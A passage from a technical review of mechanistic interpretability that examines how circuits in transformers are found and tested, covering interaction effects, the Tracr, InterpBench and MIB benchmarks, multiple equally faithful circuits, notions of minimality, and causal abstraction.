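To find a circuit, they learn a mask that keeps as few nodes as possible while meeting a target loss on the task. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or one channel that a layer reads from or writes to in the residual stream. They jointly ablate all the other nodes by fixing them at their average values at once. They also rescale the circuit's final logits to improve its fit, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with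 the same pretraining loss. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance.

Gao and colleagues' best evidence comes from new inputs. One circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

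Even this circuit contained redundancy. Two attention layers wrote closely matching signals to the same channel, so the researchers deleted the later layer's signal and scaled up the earlier one. They had good reason to consider the later signal redundant, since replacing it with a linear function of the earlier one raised the pretraining loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting it. This simplified the description of the circuit, but the model still contained the redundancy. The researchers warn that using this operation too freely can hide overlapping functions.

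Gao and colleagues write that "our circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". Swapping values that supposedly had the same meaning worked for some tasks but not others. In early experiments, resampling the irrelevant nodes was a much harder test to pass than mean ablation.

They defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural states should harm performance much more often than help it, so the test is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. The six-piece circuit for "her" is a counterexample, although it comes from an ordinary model and a different kind of ablation. A mask trained to lower task loss may find cases where removing parts helps.

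Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. The team has trained sparse models to match the internal states of an existing ordinary model. In two examples, they changed one node in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model's output moved in the expected direction both times, though less strongly in one.

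### Where the interactions go

The best evidence that choosing different parts can reduce interaction comes from attention in the VPD model. Several layer 1 heads attend to recent tokens, so they would look like overlapping components if researchers used heads as the parts. In the weight decomposition, one query piece and one key piece account for much of this behaviour across the heads. Ablating that query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating most other query pieces had little effect.

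But the new parts interact with each other. Leaving out the adjustment for token position, a head's attention score from a position with state $h$ to an earlier one with state $h'$ is

$$\sum_{c,c'} (V_c \cdot h)\,(U_c \cdot U_{c'})\,(V_{c'} \cdot h')$$

where $c$ runs over query pieces and $c'$ over key pieces. Every term is a product, so removing either piece removes the whole term. For example, one query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "was". It usually matters when "it" or "there" comes before the verb, but not when "she" does, because it needs a matching key piece. This is still an interaction, but it is now between two parts that researchers can describe.

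Whether two parts seem to interact also depends on how researchers measure the output. On the bracket-closing prompt, ablating either of two MLP pieces lowered the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.158 or 0.243, and ablating both lowered it to 0.046. The same four numbers give three different results:

| Scale | Sum of the single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.69 | 0.50 |
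| Log probability | 2.05 | 2.48 |
| Log-odds | 3.19 | 3.22 |

The pieces seem to depend on each other when effects are measured in probability, to back each other up in log-probability, and to be nearly independent in log-odds. Log-odds are the closest of the three to a logit difference, so the effects are probably best described as nearly additive, but this result comes from one pair of pieces on one prompt. The attribution graph also shows the earlier piece feeding into the later layer, so additive effects don't mean the pieces are unconnected.

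Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that changing the unit of analysis fails in predictable ways. Any part that writes to the residual stream has a bypass that it can interact with. Grouping parts doesn't solve this, because a group's effect includes the interactions among its members, and these reappear between parts if a researcher splits the group. Treating the whole model as one part removes interactions between parts but explains nothing, which is why parameter decomposition penalises complicated components.

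Grouping by function doesn't remove the dependence between groups either. In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured 36 pairs, each with an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that detects the repeated name. All 36 cross-interactions were negative, as expected when one group relies on another's output. Any division that separates successive steps of a computation is likely to have such dependencies.

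Their experiments cover heads, groups of heads and MLP layers, but not sparse features or pieces of weights. For those, the argument is purely mathematical. It shows that interactions can occur, but they could be much smaller than those between heads. In a preliminary analysis, Braun and colleagues found that their pieces combine more simply inside MLP layers than in the worst case. They suggest that training pieces to be removable discourages interaction, because a piece that interacts with many others is hard to remove safely.

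A small, faithful circuit may still contain many interactions, so circuit size and faithfulness can't show whether different parts would interact less. To test this more directly, researchers could divide one model in four ways, into heads, neurons, sparse features and weight pieces, and study the same behaviour each time. For each division, they would ablate many sets of parts, matched for total damage, and compare each set's joint effect with the sum of its parts' individual effects. They would also count error terms and remainders as parts and let attention weights respond to each ablation, since omitting those terms or freezing attention could hide interactions.

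## Tests on models with known mechanisms and on shared benchmarks

Researchers who look for a circuit in GPT-2 have no known correct circuit to check their result against. Even the published circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) is an approximation, so a method that disagrees with it may be wrong or may have found something that Wang and colleagues missed. Researchers can address this by building networks with a known mechanism and checking whether a method recovers it. They can also run many methods on the same ordinary models and compare how well the circuits reproduce the models' behaviour.

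### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation applied to each position separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that selects positions and averages a value over them becomes an attention head.

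One program computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x":

1. Set a variable to 1 wherever the character is "x" and to 0 elsewhere.
2. At each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the variable over the selected positions.

For the text "xacx", the output is 1, ½, ⅓, ½. In the compiled model, one MLP layer does the first step and one attention head does the other two.

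The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable, and reserves them throughout the network. This model's stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the "x" variable and one for the answer. The model has no normalisation layers. Because the compiler placed every variable, researchers know which components a discovery method should find.

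Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on such models as a minimum bar, because the models are much simpler and tidier than trained ones. They tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the uncompressed model. It apparently encoded each item's target position differently, so the original program no longer exactly described its mechanism.

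### Why compiled models show so little interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction term INT, the difference between a component's noising and denoising effects, in 129 compiled Tracr programs. In 99 of them, the magnitude of INT was below $10^{-5}$ for every component and input pair. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output.

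They attribute this to the separate directions. Patching a component affects only the operations that read its variable, so INT can be nonzero only if one of those operations also reads something else that differs between the two inputs. In the "x" program, the attention head reads the "x" variable and the positions, and the positions are the same for every input.

A program that compares two counts is different. Suppose it outputs 1 if a text has more "x"s than "y"s, and 0 otherwise. The clean text has three "x"s and one "y", and the corrupted text has one "x" and three "y"s. Patching the "x" count in either direction produces a tie, so the output is 0 and

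$$\text{INT} = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$$

In the 99 programs without measurable interaction, noising and denoising give every component the same score. A benchmark built from these programs therefore can't be used to show that one direction of patching misses components that the other finds, even though the two rankings sometimes barely agree in GPT-2 medium and XL. These programs also don't test whether a method can find two components that back each other up at a shared operation, because such a pair would produce a negative INT.

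Joint ablations can still be non-additive when INT is zero. For example, if the clean text in the "x" program is "xacx" and the corrupted text is "aacx", the correct fractions at the last position are ½ and ¼. Noising the MLP layer, the attention head, or both lowers the output by ¼. The single effects sum to ½, so the cross-interaction is −¼, even though each component has an INT of zero. Compiled models can therefore test whether a method handles components in series, even when they can't test whether it handles backups.

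### InterpBench

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained transformers to implement known circuits, which gives them more realistic weights than compiled models have. The collection contains 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. The researchers assign each step of the target circuit to a component of a new transformer, then train it with three penalties:

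- **Behaviour.** The model gives a wrong answer on an ordinary input.
- **Assigned components.** The researchers patch an assigned component from another input, and the output differs from what the target circuit would give after the same patch.
- **Unassigned components.** They patch a component with no assigned step, and the output differs from the correct answer.

In models trained with an earlier method that lacked the third penalty, components outside the intended circuit often performed part of the computation. With the penalty, patching any one component outside the circuit had almost no effect in the 16 models that Gupta and colleagues studied most closely.

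The third penalty can miss unassigned components that affect the output, because training patches them one at a time. If the model works normally as long as either of two components keeps its usual value, both could avoid the penalty. When Gupta and colleagues ablated all the unassigned components together, accuracy fell sharply in some models, especially those that output a number. In the model trained on the "x" program, only 28.9% of outputs stayed within 0.1 of the original value, and 84.1% stayed within 0.25.

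Gupta and colleagues point out that ablating many components at once can easily put a model in an off-distribution state, and that numerical outputs are more sensitive to small changes. Hidden redundancy could also explain the drop. So could many small effects adding up, because Gupta and colleagues counted a numerical output as changed only if it moved by at least 0.05. A better check would take the values of all unassigned components from a single other input, so that the values stay consistent with each other. If the output still changed, the supposedly known circuit would be incomplete.

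Which components count as part of the known circuit also depends on the value used to replace their outputs. Single components outside the circuit had almost no effect under mean ablation, but some had large effects under zero ablation. In one model, zero-ablating the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs. Training allows these components to make a constant contribution, which zero ablation removes.

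Gupta and colleagues then compared five discovery methods by their AUC, here the probability that a random edge in the true circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it. ACDC, a greedy search that removes edges with small effects, did clearly better than a method that learns a mask over components ($p \approx 0.0004$). Earlier comparisons on hand-analysed circuits had not shown a clear difference between the two.

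Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each edge from a single gradient, did poorly. A version with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between two inputs, did about as well as ACDC. These results may reflect the models more than the methods. Gupta and colleagues found that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the models passed every patching test on the validation data.

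The InterpBench paper calls its benchmark a worst-case test because a method that fails on such small models won't work on large ones. The small gradients in InterpBench's models are a reason to doubt this, and single-gradient attribution does much better on some ordinary models in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) than on InterpBench.

### How MIB scores a circuit

MIB, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents a particular variable. Its four main tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The five models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a small transformer trained on a simplified IOI circuit, as in InterpBench. Not every model is tested on every task. GPT-2 small, for example, can do only IOI.

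In the circuit track, each method scores the model's edges or components. The evaluators use the scores to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. For each one, they replace everything outside the circuit with its values on a counterfactual prompt and calculate the faithfulness ratio $f$. If $C_k$ is the circuit containing a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

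The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, even if they outperform the full model. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits are from matching the model, so 0 is best. If $f$ were 1.2 over half the range of sizes and 0.8 over the other half, CPR would be 1 and CMD would be 0.2.

Both scores give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges make up half of each integral, while those with up to 1% make up a hundredth. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 1% and matched the model perfectly from 2% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.014. That is close to perfect, even though the method failed at the sizes a person would find easiest to understand. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, almost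 the same as random selection.

### Which methods led

The table shows the original public-test results, averaged over the circuit track's eleven pairings of an ordinary model with a task. The last column shows the AUC on the small model with a known circuit. MIB's leaderboards accept new submissions, so the order may have changed since 2025.

| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) | AUC |
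|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution, gradients averaged between inputs | 0.07 | 1.62 | 0.71 |
| Edge attribution, single gradient | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Edge attribution, gradients averaged between activations | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| Neuron attribution, gradients averaged | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Information flow routes | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Averaging gradients between inputs gave the best overall results, leading clearly on CPR and slightly on CMD. Its CPR reached 3.70 for IOI in Gemma-2, so its circuits' advantage over the fully ablated model, averaged over circuit sizes, was nearly four times the full model's. A high CPR is therefore poor evidence that a circuit explains how the model normally behaves.

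The methods rank differently by AUC. Information flow routes, which score an edge by how similar one component's output is to the next one's input, have the same AUC as the method with the best CMD, but a much worse CMD. This comparison uses only one small model, so it is weak evidence about the methods, but it shows that circuits can overlap equally well with the true circuit and still differ in how well they reproduce behaviour.

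Exact patching of each edge, which the gradient methods only approximate, had the lowest CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02. But in Qwen-2.5 its CMD was 0.49 for IOI and 0.56 for multiple-choice questions, and its AUC was 0.28, worse than random. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because the effect of ablating one edge may be a poor guide to the effect of ablating many.

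MIB gives mixed support to the second reason. A mask-learning method that considers many edges at once scored 0.03 and 0.20 on the same two Qwen tasks, far better than exact patching. But averaging gradients between activations scored even better, at 0.01 and 0.04.

The toy OR and AND networks suggest another possible reason why averaged gradients do well. Suppose the values of components $A$ and $B$ rise together from 0 to 1 as the input moves from corrupted to clean. In the OR network, the output's slope with respect to $A$ is 3 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. In the AND network, it is 0 for the first half and 3 for the second. The average is 1.5 in both networks, so $A$ and $B$ each get a score of 1.5.

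Averaging therefore finds the components that noising misses in the OR network and that denoising misses in the AND network. But it also gives $A$ and $B$ scores of 1.5 in the additive network, so the average doesn't show whether they are redundant, dependent on each other or independent.

### The causal variable track

In MIB's other track, researchers propose an algorithm and identify the features in a hidden vector that supposedly represent one of its variables. For "17 + 25", the variable might be the carried 1. If the evaluators replace those features with their values from "30 + 47", which has no carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. On most tasks, the score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

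Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains directions to make the swaps work, generally did best. On multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2, it averaged 79% across layers for the position of the correct answer, compared with 56% for individual neurons, 48% for sparse autoencoder features and 43% for swapping the whole vector. No method found good evidence of a carry variable. Gemma-2's results were at chance, and the best layer in Llama-3.1 reached 66%, compared with 46% for swapping the whole vector.

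DAS has an advantage because its training objective closely matches what the track measures. The subspace patching illusion is also a concern, since a trained direction can produce the predicted answer through a normally dormant pathway. The reported results cover one variable at a time, so they don't show whether two variables interact as the proposed algorithm predicts.

### Which interactions the circuit scores include

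Let $\bar{C}$ be everything outside a circuit $C$, and let $E(S)$ be the drop in the logit difference from ablating a set $S$. The definition of faithfulness then gives

$$1 - f(C) = \frac{E(\bar{C})}{E(C \cup \bar{C})}$$

The numerator contains the single effects of the omitted components plus every interaction among them. The denominator also includes interactions between the circuit and the rest of the model, but it is the same for every circuit, so it can't help distinguish good circuits from bad ones.

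A circuit can be fully faithful with only one of two redundant components, so CPR and CMD penalise a method for leaving out both but not for leaving out one.

Dormant backups go undetected for the same reason. The backup heads in the IOI circuit matter much more as a group once the name movers are removed. Testing a circuit that contains the name movers but not the backups measures the backups' effect only while the name movers are working. Finding a fully dormant backup doesn't improve a method's CPR or CMD score and may worsen it, because the backup takes up space that a more useful component could have filled.

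Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that MIB has no automated completeness score for its ordinary models. They considered ablating the circuit and measuring the remaining performance, but ablating only part of a circuit can destroy performance, so a large drop doesn't show that the circuit is complete. Their model with a known circuit does allow a check for missing edges. That circuit is a simplified IOI circuit from InterpBench, in which one step detects the repeated name, the next passes the information on and the last produces the answer. It has no backup or negative heads, so even a perfect AUC wouldn't show that a method can find them.

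### What a test for interactions would need

A benchmark for interactions would need models with known AND and OR structures, including backups that do nothing until another component fails. Tracr could provide simple cases, such as a program that computes the same fact by two separate routes and combines the results with "or", or one that computes two different facts and combines them with "and". The 30 programs with measurable interaction are an obvious place to start. Reporting their results separately would show whether a method's success depends on the 99 easier ones.

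Making the models more realistic would require changing InterpBench's training. The researchers would have to patch the two copies of a redundant component both separately and together, and penalise the model if it didn't respond as the target circuit would. They would also have to patch unassigned components in groups, to prevent the model from developing redundancy that isn't in the target circuit.

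The scoring would also have to change. The benchmark could take sets of components inside the circuit, outside it and across its boundary, use each method to predict the effect of ablating each set, and compare the predictions with the measured effects. A method that gave two components the right individual scores but didn't detect that one backs up the other would wrongly predict the effect of ablating both. The sets would have to be large enough to include all copies of a redundant component, since ablating two out of three might have no effect.

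Neither InterpBench nor MIB tests for interactions in this way. Chen, Yang and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with known AND and OR gates, which has the right kind of structure but is very small.

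## When several explanations pass the same tests

Two very different circuits can both reproduce a model's behaviour, and two different algorithms can both predict how it responds to interventions. But researchers who score a method against one known circuit assume that the network has a single correct explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that explanations of neural networks are not identifiable under the field's usual criteria.

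### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could run every possible circuit alone, with the rest of the network deleted, and they found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. On average, a circuit had 536 interpretations that fitted its activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

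They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to map them onto the neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This makes sense because XOR has only four possible inputs, so matching its output is an easy test.

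The totals overstate the number of substantially different explanations. A circuit didn't have to be minimal to count, so adding an idle neuron to a working circuit can produce another one. It is harder to dismiss the finding that two different algorithms both fit perfectly.

### How redundancy multiplies circuits

Suppose a computation has ten steps, and either of two components can carry out each step. A smallest circuit contains one component from each pair, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ such circuits. For each one, there is exactly one other that shares none of its components.

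Many circuits can also pass the same test when no component backs up another. Suppose ten components each add 0.5 to a logit difference that would otherwise be −1, so the full model's logit difference is 4. Any three components bring it to 0.5, which is enough for the right answer, so 120 circuits of three components work. All ten components are active in the intact model, and their effects on the logit difference are additive. The circuits seem equivalent to the full model only because accuracy doesn't measure how far the logit difference is above zero. Comparing logit differences would rule out all 120, since each gives 0.5 instead of 4.

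In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove a general result for models whose output is approximately a sum of contributions from edges. The number of possible sums grows so fast with model size that some very different sets of edges must give nearly the same total. If the model also scores the right answer well above the alternatives, those sets all give the same answer.

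### Nearly disjoint circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues then looked for such circuits in GPT-2, using a method that learns which of the model's roughly 32,500 edges to keep. After finding one circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Each circuit had to work with all edges outside it set to zero.

Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both chose the correct name every time but shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across the two. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, although two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 edges. For eight other sets of test sentences, the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

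They also collected 20 IOI circuits, averaging about 930 edges each, and found only 11 edges common to all of them. They take this as evidence that the circuits have no common core. But 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the search kept these 11 despite the penalty for reusing them. The 11 edges alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time. So the experiments are strong evidence against a unique circuit but weaker evidence against a shared core.

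A chain of three of those edges was enough for 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the input to MLP 0, then to the value input of L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. L10H7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of names it attends to. With its query and key inputs set to zero, it probably attends about equally to every word, so it would lower the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary". If so, the three-edge circuit solves the task by a shortcut that differs from how the intact model works.

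Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. An experimenter who removed one edge at a time would conclude that the model needs none of them. (Cutting a second link in a single chain should do little, so some of this effect probably travels by other routes.)

All 20 circuits contain these three edges, which also weakens the evidence for completeness. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed one of the circuits from the model, average accuracy fell to 46%. Such a drop would normally suggest that the circuit contains most of the mechanism, but removing the three edges alone does even more damage. The test therefore provides little evidence about the other 900 or so edges in each circuit.

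Whether the core is indispensable depends on how broadly the researcher defines the task. Without any of the three edges, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole, but it did find accurate circuits once the researchers separated sentences by the order of the names.

Requiring circuits to match the model's behaviour more closely also left fewer alternatives. With another method that learns which edges to keep, circuits trained only to choose the right name overlapped by as little as 6%, while those that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token overlapped by at least 34%.

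### Different circuits, similar behaviour

Two circuits with different edges may carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the beginning of the sequence again, and must produce the word that came next the first time. The task stays the same whether the words are common or rare.

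One study extracted circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, it used four bands of word frequency and a mixed control, and ran the extraction three times on each with new data. This gave 75 circuits.

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the averages were 38.5% and 36.6%. A researcher comparing only the edges might conclude that the model handles common and rare words differently, but further tests gave little support for this:

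- Edges that seemed specific to one condition improved accuracy in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in their own.
- In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.
- Repeated extractions from the same band gave circuits that worked equally well on each other's data. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three.

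Accuracy on other words is limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because any correct method of copying should work for both common and rare words. Two other results are more convincing. First, the edges common to all conditions included many of the heads already known to carry out copying and, in the 1-billion-parameter model, every head that the researchers classed as an induction head. Second, when the researchers trained small transformers to use different components for two different rules, the same procedure detected the difference. It could still miss very small differences, or differences inside a component.

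The way researchers test a circuit can hide how much its edges matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the selected edges with keeping every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one selected edge. For the edges common to all conditions, the second method raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. Two circuits can therefore seem equally faithful because the test restores edges that one of them lacks.

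### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can also be stable merely because the model uses the same components for everything. To measure this, Li and Subramani extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, made up of the top 10% of components by attribution score. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits, then calculated how much of a typical example's circuit these components covered.

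When they scored components with gradients averaged between inputs, the results were:

| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit covered by the task circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP layers are consistent across examples but hardly specific to the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Neuron circuits are more specific to the task but less consistent across examples. Sparse autoencoder features gave results close to those for neurons in the one model tested.

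The circuits depended even more on the attribution method than on the task. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits of heads and MLP layers that overlapped by 23% on average. With the gradient method alone, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Finding different circuits with two methods therefore doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms, and a high overlap between tasks is poor evidence that the model solves them in the same way.

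### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit when several are faithful. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four versions of this requirement. They illustrate them with a network that combines six components by XOR, so that the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0$$

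The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$, so the full network outputs $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs $x_2$ for every input.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
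| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

The circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ shows why removing components one at a time isn't enough to establish which are necessary. Without $v_1$, the output is always 0. Removing only $v_2$ or only $v_3$ makes the output $x_1 \oplus x_2$. All three components therefore seem necessary, but $v_1$ alone still gives the correct output when $v_2$ and $v_3$ are removed together.

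A greedy search that removes one component at a time can get stuck in the same way. Starting from all six components, it can remove only $v_6$, because removing any of the others changes the output. It then stops at $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$. That circuit is locally minimal too, although removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together would leave a faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the search keeps component $i$ because the current circuit is unfaithful without it. If a later, smaller circuit were faithful without $i$, adding back the other removed components would preserve faithfulness, so the earlier circuit would also have been faithful without $i$. This contradicts the reason for keeping $i$, so no later removal can make it unnecessary.

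Ordinary faithfulness isn't monotonic, because adding a component such as a negative name mover can make a circuit worse. Hadad and colleagues restore monotonicity by requiring the circuit to work for every combination of values that the outside components could take within a chosen range. Adding one of those components to the circuit then can't break it, because the component takes its true value, which is one of the values the circuit already had to work for.

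Researchers have tested whether circuits in small image classifiers stay faithful when the input changes slightly, using software that proves properties of neural networks over continuous ranges of inputs. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10 images, circuits found without proofs stayed faithful under all small changes to the input in only 46.5% of cases. Circuits found with the proof software did so in every case and were slightly larger, with an average of 19 filters rather than 16. But each took about 50 minutes to find, compared with a quarter of a second for the ordinary circuits, and the software can't yet handle the largest models.

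Even the strictest form of minimality doesn't guarantee a unique circuit. In the earlier network, $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable sources and $C$ reads them. Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a group of components whose altered values break any circuit that leaves out the whole group. Here the smallest blocking sets are $\{C\}$ and $\{A, B\}$. If faithfulness is monotonic, a smallest circuit is a smallest set containing at least one member of every blocking set, so both $\{A, C\}$ and $\{B, C\}$ qualify. Listing the blocking sets also reveals that $A$ and $B$ are redundant, which neither circuit shows by itself.

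### Statistical tests of a single circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn three ideal properties into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
- **Independence.** If the researcher removes the circuit, the remaining model's scores across inputs should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
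- **Minimality.** Removing an edge from the circuit should do more damage than removing an edge from a random path that the researcher has added to it.

They applied the tests to six published circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring completion | Fail | Fail | Pass |
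| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues' strict tests of equivalence and independence assume that a circuit is ideal, so a pass means only that the data didn't contradict this assumption. Passing is easier with a small sample, while a large enough sample can make a circuit fail over an unimportant difference. A circuit that fails may still be better than a random one, and they also provide easier tests that check this by comparing it with random circuits.

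The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so it has the same weakness as local minimality. It could accept $v_2$ and $v_3$ in the XOR example, although the circuit works with both removed. It could also reject both copies of a redundant edge, although the circuit needs one of them. The independence test is better suited to finding an omitted alternative. If the researcher removes one complete circuit and a second remains, the second circuit's scores should still follow the full model's.

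### How much of the variation is sampling noise

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a component's importance as an average over all the inputs a task could include. Researchers estimate this average from a limited sample, then use a cut-off to decide which components belong in the circuit. A small error in the estimate can therefore add or remove a component.

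Suppose two components have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.98, the effects vary independently across inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the circuit can include only one of the components. If researchers choose the one with the larger average effect across 100 inputs, they will choose the wrong one about 44% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take about 13,500 inputs.

Méloux and colleagues measured the problem by drawing 100 new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and running circuit discovery on each in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They found that the exact effects of patching single edges varied a lot between inputs, that gradient approximations added noise, and that the resulting circuits differed substantially. Changing the prompts, corruption methods or settings also produced different circuits.

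Some of this variation comes from combining different kinds of prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so it searches for a separate circuit for each template. It also introduces an attribution method that produces circuits that are more stable under resampling and comparably faithful.

A procedure can give stable results by leaving out uncertain components. *Certified Circuits* (2026) includes a component only if it is selected often enough when parts of the data are randomly deleted. Across 40 random seeds and 100 image classes, the circuits overlapped by 97.3% on average. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but a repeatable procedure can still miss a redundant component every time.

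More data reduces sampling noise but doesn't remove redundancy. In the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$, perfect measurements would still leave two equally good circuits. So if two studies disagree, it helps to test each circuit on the other study's data and to ablate the components that appear in only one circuit, first separately and then together.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

A circuit shows where a computation happens, but researchers also want to know which algorithm the circuit carries out. Causal abstraction is a formal way to state that a network implements a particular algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that corresponding interventions have matching effects.

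Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, the kind of swap that MIB's causal variable track uses. They run the algorithm on a base input but give one of its variables the value it has on a source input. They do the same to the matching part of the network and compare the two answers. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the answers agree.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Algorithm P computes $a+b$ first and then adds $c$, while algorithm Q computes $b+c$ first and then adds $a$. Both give the same output on every input, but their outputs can differ if a researcher runs them on a base input and replaces the intermediate sum with the one from a source input. With base input (1, 2, 3) and source input (4, 5, 7), P gives $9 + 3 = 12$ and Q gives $1 + 12 = 13$.

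If the network's hidden layer has one neuron for $a+b$ and another for $c$, swapping the first neuron's value gives 12, as P predicts. No swap of these neurons' values gives 13, so Q fails the test for these neurons.

Now suppose the hidden layer stores $a$, $b$ and $c$ in separate neurons and the output adds all three. The researcher can describe the same state with the coordinates $a+b$, $a-b$ and $c$. Swapping the first coordinate changes the state from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 3), and the output is 12. With $a$, $b+c$ and $b-c$ as coordinates, swapping the second gives an output of 13. Both algorithms have perfect IIA, although the network computes neither sum as a separate step. These changes of coordinates are linear, like the maps that distributed alignment search (DAS) usually learns.

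### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

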